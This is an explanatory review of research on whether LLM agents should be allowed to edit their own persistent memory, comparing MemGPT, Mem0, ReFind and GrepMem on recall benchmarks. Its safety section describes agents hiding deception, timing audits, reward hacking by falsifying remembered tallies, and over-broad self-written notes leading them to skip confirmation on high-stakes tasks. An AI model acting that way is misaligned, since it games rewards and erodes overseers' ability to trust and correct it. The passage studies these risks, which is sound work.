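# What language-model agents lose when they may not edit their own memory

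## Who may write to an agent's memory, and why some would restrict it

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by repeatedly taking actions, such as searching files, running code or sending messages, and reading the results. The software around the model, known as the harness, supplies the tools, runs the actions and determines what text the model receives at each step. The model keeps nothing between steps, so anything it needs to take into account must be in that text. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Developers call this limit the context window and measure it in tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

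An agent needs a store outside the model that persists between sessions if its work outgrows its context window or if it works with the same user again a week later. In many current systems the agent maintains this store itself, adding, correcting and deleting notes. Some safety proposals would forbid this. A write restriction is any rule that removes some or all of an agent's power to add to, change or delete its persistent memory. How much a write restriction reduces an agent's usefulness is an empirical question, and it matters because developers have little reason to keep a rule that makes their product much worse.

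### Why a longer window is not enough

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes a debugging assistant that works on one large codebase for a week without any memory. Every Monday it works out the directory layout again and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, gives reasons to doubt that putting an agent's whole history into its context window will ever be enough. Reprocessing the history at every step is wasteful, an agent that runs for decades would outgrow any likely window, and models tend to perform worse on very long inputs even when the text fits.

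A remedy that uses fewer resources is to replace old history with a running summary. Du points out that each round of summarizing drops rare details, which are sometimes the ones that matter. After a week at 50 interactions a day, an agent has had 350 interactions, and its summary has gone through at least three rounds. A first-day instruction never to call the production database directly may survive one round but be gone by the third. Du advises also keeping the raw records elsewhere.

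Du writes the resulting loop as two equations:

*a*ₜ = π(*x*ₜ, R(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ), *g*ₜ)

*M*ₜ₊₁ = U(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

At step *t* the agent receives an input *x*, such as a user's message. The function R retrieves relevant entries from the memory *M*, and the model π chooses an action *a* based on the input, the retrieved memories and its current goals *g*. The function U then updates the memory using the input, the action, the feedback *o* from the environment and any reward *r*. Du holds that U should do more than append, and that in a well-designed system it summarizes, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes. It is disputed whether appending alone could work nearly as well.

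### MemGPT: the agent edits its own memory

An agent has self-edited memory when it can add to, rewrite and delete from a persistent store while it works. The best-known design is MemGPT, which Packer, Wooders and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, released in 2023. GPT-4's context window then held about 8,000 tokens, or some 140 short messages. To work around this limit, *MemGPT* borrows a technique from operating systems, which let programs use more memory than the machine has by moving data between fast memory and disk.

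MemGPT divides the context window into three parts. The system instructions are fixed and describe the memory stores and how to use them. The working context is a fixed-size block of text for key facts about the user and the agent's persona, and it changes only when the model calls a function to edit it. The rest is a queue of recent messages, headed by a summary of the older ones that have dropped out. Two databases sit outside the window. The harness automatically records every message in recall storage, which the model can search but has no function for altering. Archival storage holds texts of any length, which the model can read and write.

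When a message comes in, the harness adds it to the queue, copies it to recall storage and runs the model. Once the text in the window passes a threshold, for instance 70% of capacity, the harness inserts an alert about memory pressure. The model can then select important information to save in the working context or archival storage. If the window fills, the harness removes a batch of messages (half a window's worth, say) and writes a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages. The removed messages stay in recall storage indefinitely.

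Packer and colleagues illustrate this with a chat that begins on 7 February, when the user mentions that their boyfriend James baked them a birthday cake. After a memory-pressure alert, the agent appends the date of the birthday and "Boyfriend named James" to its working context. A week later, on Valentine's Day, the agent asks about James, and the user says the two have broken up. The agent expresses sympathy and uses a replace call to change the stored phrase to "Ex-boyfriend named James".

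The edit removes the old phrase from the working context, but the original message about the cake is still in recall storage, where a search for "James" would find it. MemGPT thus combines an editable working context with an append-only log, whose entries are never changed or removed. If somebody took the replace function away, the log would still contain both the cake and the break-up, but the agent would have to find the two messages whenever it needed them and see that the later one overrides the earlier. Self-editing lets the agent do this work once, when it writes, instead of every time it reads. Much of the disagreement over how much a write restriction harms an agent is about how well models do this work when they read.

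### Mem0: a separate process does the writing

Mem0, a commercial memory service that developers attach to their own assistants, instead uses a separate extraction pipeline, which makes its own model calls to turn conversations into stored facts (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, *Mem0*, 2025). The acting agent only talks to the user. After each exchange, the pipeline gives a model the latest pair of messages, the ten messages before them and a summary of the conversation so far, and the model returns a list of candidate facts. For each candidate, the pipeline fetches the ten most similar facts already in the store. The model then chooses whether to ADD a new fact, UPDATE an existing one, DELETE one that the new information contradicts, or do nothing. News of the break-up would presumably have led to an UPDATE or a DELETE of the entry about James.

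Here too a language model rewrote the memory, but it was not the model working on the user's task. Read literally, a rule against agents editing their own memories would not cover such a pipeline. The pipeline has no task of its own whose results it could make look better, which removes one motive for tampering. It can still lose information through a bad edit, and by April 2026 the company had concluded that it did. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) reports replacing the four operations with ADD alone because overwriting had sometimes erased key information and deletion had removed facts that mattered later. When a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the store now keeps both cities. According to Mem0's documentation, retrieval now ranks current facts above outdated ones, and developers can still delete entries or set them to expire. An outside review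 of the open-source code, *Mem0*, last checked on 30 May 2026, found the same add-only path in use.

The redesigned Mem0 also records the agent's own statements, which the older version often ignored. If an agent tells a user that it has booked a flight for 3 March, Mem0 stores that as a fact with the same weight as anything the user says. An agent without a write function can therefore still add claims to its memory, true or false, by making them in conversation.

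### A ladder of permissions

These designs and those safety researchers recommend can be ordered by how much writing they allow, from none to free rewriting. The table shows James's case at each level.

| Permission | What it means | The memory after the break-up |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Each session starts empty | Neither James nor the break-up |
| Human-curated store | People write or approve the entries; the agent only reads | "Boyfriend" until a person corrects it |
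| Append-only log written by the harness | Software copies every message; the agent only reads | Both messages, in full and in order |
| Agent may add | The agent writes notes of its own but cannot remove any | An old note and a newer one that contradicts it |
| Agent may add and delete | The agent can also remove notes | The newer note alone, if the agent removes the old one |
| Agent may rewrite in place | The agent can change the wording of a note | One note: "Ex-boyfriend named James" |

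The steps are ordered by how much freedom they give the agent, which need not match how useful the memory is. A store carefully curated by humans may be more useful than a pile of the agent's own notes. The top two steps differ little, because an agent that can delete and add notes can do in two calls what a rewrite does in one. Real systems usually combine several steps. MemGPT, for example, has fixed instructions, a log that only the harness writes, and two stores the agent can write to.

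Between read-only and full write access, an agent may be allowed to propose any change to its memory while somebody else decides which changes take effect. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes systems by when a new entry becomes available for retrieval: at once, after consolidation (rewriting several episodes into a shorter general lesson), or only after somebody has approved it. It also calls for rollback, so that an operator can undo a bad write.

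Discussions of the subject often conflate who writes, which operations are allowed, and who controls retrieval, and the ladder does not separate them either. In Du's notation, the writer is whoever runs U, the allowed operations are what U can do, and retrieval is R. Each can change independently. Mem0 changed the operations when it dropped UPDATE and DELETE, but the pipeline still did the writing. An append-only log can be read through a fixed search that returns the ten most similar entries, or through agentic search, in which the agent writes its own queries and keeps searching until it has enough. The write permissions are the same in both cases, but the agent's success may differ a great deal.

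Filtering at retrieval can also do much of what deletion does. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes an immutable log as the source of truth, with an editable store beside it for quick use. A filter applied on reading keeps entries of low relevance out of the context window. An entry that never passes the filter has no effect on the agent, but an auditor can still find it in the log.

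### The case for a restriction

DeChant, a computer scientist at Columbia University, states the safety case most plainly. DeChant's concern is episodic memory, which in people means memory of events they took part in. A stored record of an agent's own past could help it keep a deception consistent over a long plan, learn when audits usually happen, or retain things its user would rather it forgot. Recalled episodes could also shape its plans in ways nobody foresees. But the same record would let people monitor the agent and explain what it did. To get the benefits without the dangers, DeChant proposes four principles: users should be able to interpret an agent's memories, users should be able to add and delete memories, the memories should be in a format that users can isolate and detach from the rest of the system, and agents should not be able to edit their own memories.

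Under the last principle, once a memory exists, the agent must leave it "intact and unaltered", without adding, deleting or changing anything. DeChant's general reason is that memories must remain accurate. The more specific reason is to prevent a form of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by some route other than doing the task well. For example, developers might train a cleaning robot by reinforcement, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, and base the reward on how many rooms the robot reports from memory that it has cleaned. The robot could then raise its reward either by cleaning more rooms or by changing six to nine in its memory, and changing the memory may well be easier to learn.

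This argument is sound, but only where the reward depends on a record that the agent can alter. A developer could address the concern by calculating the reward from a protected record, such as a log that the harness writes, and still let the agent edit a notebook freely. The developer could also use the protected record for monitoring. DeChant's reasoning on this point therefore supports keeping at least one record that the agent cannot edit, which is a weaker requirement than banning all edits.

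DeChant also concedes that memories "will have to be 'edited' when they are created". Raw video of a robot's day would take up too much space and be hard to search, so something must select and compress it. The text does not draw out the full consequences of this. If the agent does the selecting, it already has much of the power that the rule later denies it. The robot that may not change six to nine could write nine to begin with. For the principle to have its full effect, some other process would have to make the record. In a later essay, *Episodic memory in AI agents poses new safety risks*, DeChant repeats the rule and the concession but leaves out the reward-hacking example.

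Keeping an editable notebook beside a protected log raises another difficulty, because the notebook influences what the agent does next. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent's notes are honest but too broad. The researchers had models carry out 20 low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied, in effect, that it need not keep asking, and the agent then wrote a note. In a new session, the researchers automatically loaded either that note or the raw transcript, to keep retrieval the same, and set simulated tasks with much higher stakes, such as a large payment run. Each task contained a reason to stop and ask, or a problem that an optional check would reveal.

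Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in fewer than 1% of episodes on average. With their own notes, the rate rose to between 66 and 81% for Sonnet and between 35 and 58% for Opus. With raw transcripts, it rose to between 10 and 60% across the two models. A transcript is no broader than the conversation it records, so it causes harm only when the agent reads too much into it. The agent can misread a note in the same way, but it can also introduce an error when writing the note, and 93% of 599 notes were judged broader than what the user had said. Transcripts were no safer than notes on tasks where the agent worked through a batch of already reviewed decisions that included one harmful item. On these tasks, Sonnet acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either kind of memory, and transcripts did slightly more harm than notes for the two Opus models tested.

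For someone deciding who may write to an agent's memory, these findings give qualified support for logs over notes, because a log written by the harness removes only one of the two sources of error. Requiring approval may help less than one would hope. Ratings of how broad a note was did not consistently predict how much unsafe behaviour followed, so a reviewer who looks only for sweeping language would let some harmful notes through. Liang and colleagues chose every test task to lie outside the situation for which the memory was appropriate, so their figures measure how much notes can reduce safety, but not how much the same notes help where they do apply.

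An agent's notes can also contain other people's instructions. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that agents without checks on what they write to memory save harmful instructions as trusted facts, and that they often lose dates and links to sources when they condense logs into general rules. Most remedies in the recent literature are less strict than DeChant's ban. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) would let only curated processes write to long-term stores and would quarantine user-generated content until someone has vetted it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) asks for writes with a stated scope and a record of their origin, and calls "minimal, reviewable, and revocable persistence" the safest default.

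All of these proposals still let people edit an agent's memory. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) would have regulators ensure that users can easily find, correct and delete what an agent has stored about them. DeChant admits some tension here, since the rule requires a format that users can easily change but agents cannot. A user who wants something forgotten would need a control outside the agent's reach, because the agent could not delete the memory if asked.

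### Capability cost

DeChant leaves open whether there will be "a trade-off between safety and usefulness", and suggests accuracy, speed and memory use as possible measures. The question needs a more exact form before evidence can answer it. Let *S* be a score on some set of tasks. The capability cost of a write restriction is then

capability cost = *S*(self-edited memory) − *S*(best design that the restriction permits),

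with model, task, search tools and token budget the same on both sides. If an agent completes 70 tasks in a hundred with self-edited memory and 66 with the best append-only design, the cost of the append-only rule is four percentage points.

The comparison should use the best design the rule permits, because a rule that forbids rewriting allows anything from a bare list of old messages with a poor search function to a well-indexed log that the agent can query repeatedly. Comparing a polished self-editing system with the bare list would measure how little work went into the list. Nobody has tried every permitted design, so a measured loss is more likely to be too high than too low, provided that the experimenters put as much effort into the self-editing system as into the restricted one.

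An agent can perform better when it may not edit its own memory. An ideal agent could never do worse for having the choice, since it could leave its memory alone, but actual models overwrite things they later need and generalize from too little. A rule that stops them may raise their scores. Mem0 gave reasons like these for dropping UPDATE and DELETE, but its redesign can't be used to measure the effect of dropping them, because the company also changed the retrieval system and began storing the agent's own statements in the same release.

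Studies in this literature often change several things at once, and four of these differences can be mistaken for an effect of write permissions. The most common is a difference in search tools. In the main conversational test of MemGPT, Packer and colleagues gave the comparison models a lossy summary of five earlier conversations, while MemGPT could search the full text of all five. MemGPT did far better. But the text it searched was in recall storage, which the agent cannot edit, so the result shows the advantage of a searchable log over a summary and provides little evidence about self-editing.

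Token budgets differ just as widely. Chhikara and colleagues compared systems that gave the answering model between 127 tokens of memory (LangMem, an open-source memory tool) and about 26,000 (the whole conversation). Mem0 gave it 1,764. These counts exclude the tokens a pipeline uses in its own model calls when it writes to memory. An agent that edits its notes also uses tokens for each edit that a plain log does not need. A fair comparison has to count the tokens used to write memory as well as those supplied to the answering model.

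The choice of model matters because an agent must be able to use its memory tools to benefit from them. MemGPT did markedly worse at answering questions from documents when it ran on GPT-3.5, which was poor at function calls. On a task that required chained lookups, it did worse with GPT-4 Turbo than with the older GPT-4, although GPT-4 Turbo did better without MemGPT. The loss from barring memory edits on one model may therefore not hold for its successor, and might even become a gain.

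The length of the history determines whether it tests an agent's memory. The conversations in the benchmark that Chhikara and colleagues used average 26,000 tokens, which fits easily into a modern context window, and pasting in the whole conversation gave better answers than any memory system they tested. Mem0's developers caution that larger windows, stronger models or more aggressive retrieval can raise scores on small benchmarks without any improvement in the memory. A write restriction that doesn't hurt performance on a history of that length might still hurt it considerably on one of ten million tokens, where an agent that relies on a log must pick the right entry out of many near-duplicates.

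## Scores on recalling long conversations

Most published measurements of agent memory come from recall tests, in which a system reads a long conversation and then answers questions about it. These tests favour logs that keep every message in one respect, because nearly every answer is somewhere in the transcript. An edited store can help only by making the answer easier to find or use. Recall tests can show whether rewriting a conversation in advance works better than searching it afterwards, but they show little about agents that learn from their own work.

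### How the two main tests work

LoCoMo, which Maharana and colleagues published in 2024, contains conversations between pairs of fictional people. According to *Hippocampus* (2026), two language models play the speakers, guided by personas and timelines of linked events, and human editors then refine the dialogue for consistency. Researchers now mostly use a set of ten conversations. *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) gives their average length as 27 sessions, 588 turns and about 17,400 tokens, well below the 26,000 tokens that Chhikara and colleagues counted.

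The set has 1,986 questions, but *LycheeMemory V2* (2026), like most work in the field, uses only 1,540 of them for scoring. Of these, *AMA* (2026) counts 841 as single-hop, which need one fact from one session, and 282 as multi-hop, which need information from several sessions. Another 321 concern dates and the order of events, and 96 "open-domain" questions require general knowledge as well as memory. The remaining 446 rest on false premises, as *RecMem* (2026) explains, and Chhikara and colleagues dropped them because the dataset has no correct answers for them. The usual scoring therefore doesn't penalize a system for inventing memories of things that never happened.

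A second language model usually grades the answers. Counting the words that an answer shares with the correct one works badly, because an answer that gave Alice's birth month as July instead of March would still score well. But Chhikara and colleagues told their judge model to be generous and to pass any answer that "touches on the same topic as the gold answer". In their example, the question is what someone got on their last trip to Hawaii, and the correct answer is a shell necklace. A judge that followed the instructions literally could pass an answer that named a different souvenir.

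Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed *LongMemEval* to be closer to the way people use assistants. They noted that LoCoMo has no questions about what an assistant said earlier or about facts that the user has since updated. A model wrote background stories about imaginary users and proposed questions, and human experts filtered and rewrote all the questions. The researchers put each piece of evidence needed for an answer in a chat about something else. For instance, a user who has bought a car might mention it only while asking for help with insurance. They then shuffled these chats among unrelated ones. The shorter version of the test gives the system about 115,000 tokens per question, and the longer one about 1.5 million.

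Thirty of the 500 questions have false premises, and the correct response to these is that the assistant does not know. GPT-4o grades the answers, using a separate prompt for each type of question. Wu and colleagues found that its grades matched those of human experts more than 97% of the time.

ChatGPT provided an early case of a system that did worse because it rewrote its memory. In August 2024, researchers typed short histories of three to six sessions into ChatGPT, whose memory feature at the time kept a list of facts about the user, and asked 97 questions in new sessions. ChatGPT running GPT-4o answered 58% correctly, while GPT-4o with the whole history in its context answered 92%. The researchers observed that ChatGPT tended to overwrite crucial information as the chats went on. The sample was small (ChatGPT with the weaker GPT-4o mini scored higher, at 71%), and the product has since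 changed.

Wu and colleagues also compared ways of storing the longer histories. Replacing the original exchanges with extracted facts lowered accuracy overall but raised it on questions that drew on several sessions, perhaps because short, uniform facts are easier to compare. The best design kept every exchange word for word and added the extracted facts to the search index. With ten exchanges retrieved, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 67% to 72%. An append-only rule can allow such an index, since it helps the system search the log without changing it.

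### Mem0, Letta and a file of old messages

The early evidence for MemGPT came from the smaller test that compared its searchable log with summaries. Packer and colleagues used human-written conversations of five sessions, each about a dozen messages long, and had a model write questions answerable only from those sessions. In the first version of their paper, from October 2023, MemGPT answered 82.4% correctly. GPT-4 answered 63.0% correctly with a lossy summary of all five sessions, but 79.2% when it received the fifth session in full and a summary of the other four, which closed most of the gap with MemGPT.

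Another of their experiments gives some support to MemGPT's editable working context. The agent had to open a new conversation with a remark that drew on what it knew about the user, and the researchers measured how closely the remark resembled the nearest fact in the user's profile. Openers scored 0.82 with the working context and 0.75 with only the searchable log, because MemGPT seldom searched the log before writing one. A short profile that is always in the context window therefore helps in a way that a log doesn't, but it would be just as visible to the agent if a person or an extraction pipeline had written it.

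In 2025, Chhikara and colleagues tested many more systems on LoCoMo, using GPT-4o mini to write the answers. Mem0 scored 66.9%, or 68.4% in a variant that also stored relations between people and things as a graph. Zep, a commercial rival, scored 66.0%, and OpenAI's memory feature scored 52.9%. A model that read the whole conversation did best, at 72.9%, but the slowest 5% of its responses took more than 17 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for Mem0.

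A plain search of the transcript, the closest thing to an append-only log in this comparison, reached 61.0% at best, six points below Mem0. The search was weak, since it ran only once for each question and returned at most two passages. At the best setting each passage was 256 tokens long, so the model saw about 512 tokens, while Mem0 supplied 1,764. Chhikara and colleagues stopped at two passages on the grounds that more would have covered the entire conversation. That is true for their longest passages, which were 8,192 tokens, but seven passages of 256 tokens would have supplied about as much text as Mem0 and covered only a small part of the conversation. These figures therefore can't separate how much of Mem0's six-point lead came from extracting facts and how much from showing the model more text.

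The papers may also label question types differently. Weighting Mem0's four scores by the number of questions of each type in *AMA* gives a total of 62.1%, not the published 66.9%. The published total comes out exactly if the 841 questions that *AMA* calls single-hop are the ones that Chhikara and colleagues call open-domain, and if their single-hop and multi-hop categories contain 282 and 96 questions. The same assignment reproduces the total for the graph variant. So multi-hop scores taken from different papers may cover different questions, which would make them a poor basis for comparing systems.

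In August 2025 Letta, a company founded on the work of the MemGPT team, published a reply, *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory*. Letta's researchers put each LoCoMo conversation into a file and attached it to an agent running on GPT-4o mini. The agent could search the file by meaning or for exact words. It had to begin with a search, and could then keep searching with its own queries until it was ready to answer. For example, if asked how Calvin stays motivated when faced with setbacks, it could search for "Calvin motivation setbacks". The agent scored 74.0%, against the 68.5% that Letta quotes for Mem0's graph variant.

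Letta's customers can build agents that edit their own memories, but this agent only read a file supplied to it, and none of the tools Letta describes could alter that file. The 74.0% is therefore evidence for agentic search, not for self-editing. Letta likewise attributes an agent's recall more to how well it uses its search tools than to how the store is organized. The lead over Mem0 is less certain than it appears, because Letta compared its result with Mem0's published score instead of rerunning Mem0 alongside its own agent.

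Letta also objected to how Mem0's paper treated MemGPT. Letta's researchers could find no way to load LoCoMo's old conversations into MemGPT without major changes to the code, and they say Mem0 did not respond when they asked how it had obtained MemGPT's scores. Mem0's paper lists MemGPT among systems with previously published results on LoCoMo and gives it only word-overlap scores, with no score from the judge model, so Chhikara and colleagues probably copied the numbers from earlier work and did not run MemGPT themselves. In that case the objection applies to whoever ran it first, and the MemGPT row is still poor evidence about self-edited memory.

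In a later comparison of rivals, Mem0's *State of AI Agent Memory 2026* lists Letta's 74.0% without addressing the complaint. It attributes the result to file storage with "no dedicated retrieval tooling", which is misleading because Letta had indexed the file for search by meaning and built the agent around its search tools.

### ReFind: searching the unedited log

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App*, took the idea further with a system called ReFind, which leaves the log unmodified and calls no model to prepare it. A standard keyword formula, BM25, ranks conversation turns by the search words they contain. For each question, the agent may search up to four times and copies promising turns into temporary notes. A second model call then answers the question from those notes.

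Four features adapt the search to chats. The first returns the two turns before and after each match, so that the agent can see what a word like "it" refers to. A date filter lets the agent restrict a search to, say, January 2023. Another feature hides sessions that earlier searches have already returned. The last gives a turn credit for belonging to a session with many matches:

score(*c*) = 1/(60 + *r*₁(*c*)) + 1/(60 + *r*₂(*c*))

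Here *r*₁ is the rank of the turn *c* among all turns, and *r*₂ is the rank of its session among all sessions. A turn that ranks tenth but is in the top-ranked session scores about 0.031, more than the roughly 0.027 for a turn that ranks second but is in the thirtieth-ranked session.

Li and colleagues tested ReFind with GPT-4o mini on 2,800 questions from six benchmarks, and it averaged 58.2%. HippoRAG 2, which links the people and things in a text into a graph, averaged 53.2%, the best score among systems that build a structure in advance. A single keyword search averaged 48.8%, MemGPT 28.0% and Mem0 25.1%. The researchers took all the rival scores from MemoryAgentBench, the 2025 collection of tests on which they ran ReFind, so Mem0's score predates its redesign. The averages also give equal weight to tests of very different sizes. ReFind's largest leads over HippoRAG 2 were nine points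 on 400 questions about changed facts and seven points on 100 questions about single facts. On the LongMemEval questions it led by only 0.6 points.

Two of the six tests ask for the current version of a fact that has changed. These matter most for a write restriction, because the log contains both the old fact and the new one. When the answer depended on a single changed fact, ReFind got 62.7% right, HippoRAG 2 54% and MemGPT 28%. When the agent had to chain several facts together, the best score was ReFind's 8.8%. To help the answering model, the facts carried serial numbers and the prompt explained that a higher number meant a newer fact. Dates in a real chat log can also show which fact is newer, but users do not always say that they are replacing something they said before. The LongMemEval questions on changed facts are easier in another way, because the grading rules in MemoryAgentBench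 accept an answer that mentions the old value alongside the new one.

Li and colleagues removed parts of ReFind in turn to find out what drives the gain. They used the stronger GPT-5 mini and two small sets of LongMemEval questions. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over repeated runs.

| Version of ReFind | 50 questions, about 115,000 tokens each | 15 questions, about 500,000 tokens each |
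|---|---|---|
| Complete | 93.2 | 89.3 |
| No neighbouring turns | 84.0 | 84.4 |
| No credit for the session | 89.3 | 84.4 |
| No date filter | 91.3 | 84.4 |
| Seen sessions return | 92.0 | 80.0 |
| None of the four features | 78.7 | 82.2 |
| Only one search | 84.7 | 68.9 |

Neighbouring turns contribute most on the shorter histories, while being able to search again adds about 20 points on the longer ones. The rest of the right-hand column is hard to interpret because most differences there amount to about one question out of 15, or 6.7 points. Replacing keyword search with search by meaning did not help on either set.

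The version without the four features also shows that logs are not all equally useful. It let an agent search the raw record repeatedly, as Letta had done, yet on the shorter histories it scored below GPT-5 mini reading the whole history (82%) and below GraphRAG, another graph-building system (84%). GAM, an earlier system in which an agent searches unedited messages, scored 70%. An experimenter who tested only one of these two designs would have reported that keeping memory unedited lowers scores, but the difference reverses when the four features are added.

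ReFind does its work when a question arrives. It made about five model calls per question, and in the later timed runs a question took around 41 seconds. A store that a pipeline has condensed in advance can respond faster, so a write restriction may slow an agent's answers even where it does not reduce their accuracy.

### One system, several scores

Mem0 now claims much higher scores than it did in its 2025 paper. Its *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* gives its redesigned system 92.5% on LoCoMo and 94.4% on LongMemEval. But Adler and Zehavi (2026), in *Storage Is Not Memory*, report 61.4% for Mem0 on the same 1,540 LoCoMo questions. Their own system, True Memory, keeps every event word for word and leaves selection to a multi-stage retrieval process. They report 93.0% for its Pro version. Among other developers' papers, *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026) lists Mem0 at 64.2%, and *Memanto*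 (2026) lists it at 66.9%.

| Source of the figure | Mem0 on LoCoMo | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Chhikara and colleagues | 66.9% | 2025 version; GPT-4o mini answers |
| Mem0, old algorithm | 71.4% | Baseline for the redesign |
| Mem0, new algorithm | 92.5% | April 2026 version; about 7,000 tokens retrieved per question |
| Adler and Zehavi | 61.4% | GPT-4.1 mini answers |
| *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* | 64.2% | Listed beside the developers' own system |
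| *Memanto* | 66.9% | Taken from published results |

Part of the spread must come from differences between versions of Mem0's algorithm. Adler and Zehavi submitted their paper on 6 May 2026, weeks after Mem0 released its new algorithm, so they may have tested the old one. Even if they did, Mem0's own score for the old algorithm is ten points higher than theirs, and something other than the version must explain that gap.

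The model that writes the answers may explain some of the difference between scores. In *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025), the Hindsight memory system scored 83.2% on LoCoMo with a small open model and 89.6% with Gemini 3. Comparisons between papers often ignore this. *Memanto* claims a lead of 20 points over Mem0, but its final LoCoMo results used Gemini 3, while the Mem0 score it quotes came from GPT-4o mini.

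Mem0 also retrieves roughly four times as much text for the answering model as it did in 2025, now about 7,000 tokens per question. According to Chhikara and colleagues, Mem0's entire store for a LoCoMo conversation was about that size in 2025. Mem0's own caution about aggressive retrieval on small benchmarks applies here.

Graders and question sets differ too. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* tested its own system on two of the ten conversations, with 304 questions, and compared the result with scores published by others. Mem0, which sells a retrieval layer, warns that a lenient judge inflates every score and that the wording of the prompt around the retrieved text "changes accuracy more than the retrieval layer does". Zep scored 66% in Mem0's 2025 paper and about 71% in Adler and Zehavi's, while Mem0 reports that Zep claims 94.7% and that ByteRover, another developer, measured Zep at 75.1%.

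Everyone who produced these numbers had something to gain from them. Mem0 sells extracted memory, Letta sells a platform for agents that manage their own memory, and Adler and Zehavi were presenting a rival design. Li and colleagues also tested a system they had built, and one of the two institutions behind their paper is a company. Developers naturally tune their own system more carefully than the ones they compare it with, which is enough to explain the pattern without fraud. Results that go against the developer's interest deserve the most weight. Letta showed that an agent could do well without the self-editing that had made MemGPT known, and Mem0, after selling a store that updated and deleted memories, adopted one that only adds them.

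Mem0 also reports a score of 93.6% on LongMemEval's questions about updated facts, the category in which its add-only design should do the most harm. It acknowledges that its system can return an old fact beside the newer one. Removing outdated facts could raise the score in this category by at most 6.4 points. The score is the developer's own, and the 6.4-point limit applies only to histories of LongMemEval's size.

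Scores above 90% have been claimed for several systems, so neither test leaves much room to tell good designs apart. BEAM, a 2026 benchmark with conversations of up to ten million tokens, is harder. At one million tokens, Adler and Zehavi report 76.6% for True Memory, which stores unedited events. Mem0, which stores extracted facts, reports 64.1% at one million tokens and 48.6% at ten million. The 12-point difference at one million could be misleading because the two scores come from separate runs by developers with an interest in the results. Still, these scores are not evidence that keeping the original text becomes a handicap at that length.

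### Profiles written by people

Chhikara and colleagues, Letta, and Li and colleagues all compared automated systems. None of them used LoCoMo or LongMemEval to test a human-curated store, such as a profile that users write about themselves and the agent can only read. The nearest evidence is from the early MemGPT test, where the conversations included short, human-written descriptions of each speaker.

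When Packer and colleagues gave GPT-4 these descriptions along with the summary of past sessions, its score rose from 63.0% to 79.8%, within three points of MemGPT's score when it searched the complete log without them. The descriptions raised MemGPT's score less, from 82.4% to 84.0%, since most of their content was already in the log.

The descriptions were unusually good, however. They were meant to cover everything the speakers had revealed about themselves, and Packer and colleagues note that a well-written one should contain the answer to any of the test questions. A user who keeps a profile for an assistant will leave things out and sometimes forget to correct an entry after moving house or changing jobs. Such gaps might hardly matter over five short sessions, but LoCoMo's conversations average 27 sessions, and at that length a human-curated store would probably need a searchable log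 beside it to do as well.

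## The same model with an editable store and with an append-only log

The recall tests compared systems from different developers, often with different models, graders and amounts of retrieved text. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026) removed most of these differences. It trained one small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, separately under five memory designs, with the same training recipe, a context window of 32,768 tokens and equal limits on the number of steps. The paper's own design, GrepMem, gives the agent an append-only log that it can search but not change. Its closest rival, an imitation of MemGPT, gives the agent stores it can write to.

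### What each agent can write and search

In GrepMem, the harness copies every message, tool call and tool result into a plain-text log file. When the working context approaches 28,672 tokens, the harness prompts the agent to summarize its progress, clears the context, and restarts the agent with the original instructions and the summary. Developers call this step compaction. The harness also adds the summary to the log.

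After the first compaction, the agent gains a search tool modelled on grep, a program that finds matching lines in text files. The agent supplies a regular expression, a search pattern that can cover many variants, such as "born in 19" followed by any two digits. The tool lists the matching lines from oldest to newest and labels each with the step it came from. It shows ten lines at a time by default and never returns more than 6,000 characters in one response. It can also return just the number of matching lines. Like ReFind, GrepMem searches the original text and needs no model to prepare it.

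The MemGPT-style agent has MemGPT's three stores: an editable notepad of up to 4,000 characters, an archive it can write to and search by keyword, and the full record of its messages, which it can search only for an exact string.

As in MemGPT, the agent cannot alter that record. The experiment therefore compares a log with a log plus two writable stores. The search tools for the two logs also differ, since only the GrepMem agent can search by pattern and count matching lines.

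Each version of the model trained on up to 4,000 episodes. Of these, 70% were single research questions, 15% were sessions of three questions, and 15% were long synthetic streams of records. The training method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Only correct answers earned a reward, so the model received no separate reward for good notes or searches.

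### Ten points, nine of them from one task

The researchers tested the trained agents on five tasks. In BCP-Multi, which they built from an existing set of hard research questions, the agent gets three questions at once and has 60 turns to answer them from 100,000 documents.

*AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides two more tasks, both built from records of agents browsing the web, writing code, querying databases and playing games. Annotators wrote 12 questions about each record. In the "file" version, the agent sees the questions first and can search the record as a file. In the "stream" version, the record passes through the agent's context in pieces, and the questions come afterwards.

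The last two tasks are from ContextBench, which *Context Language Models* (Shao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces to test how well agents manage a limited context. KV Store feeds the agent thousands of keys, each with a random 24-word value, and then asks for 24 of the values. Log Triage feeds it lines from the logs of computer services and then asks 24 questions, some about single entries and some about how many entries meet a condition. The streams are 33,000 to 968,000 tokens long.

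The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training and the number of tokens the model processed per episode, including those for writing to and searching memory.

| Task | MemGPT-style | GrepMem | GrepMem's lead | Tokens, MemGPT-style | Tokens, GrepMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCP-Multi | 39.9 | 46.9 | +7.0 | 1.97 million | 1.22 million |
| AMA-Bench file | 46.4 | 46.3 | −0.1 | 674,000 | 560,000 |
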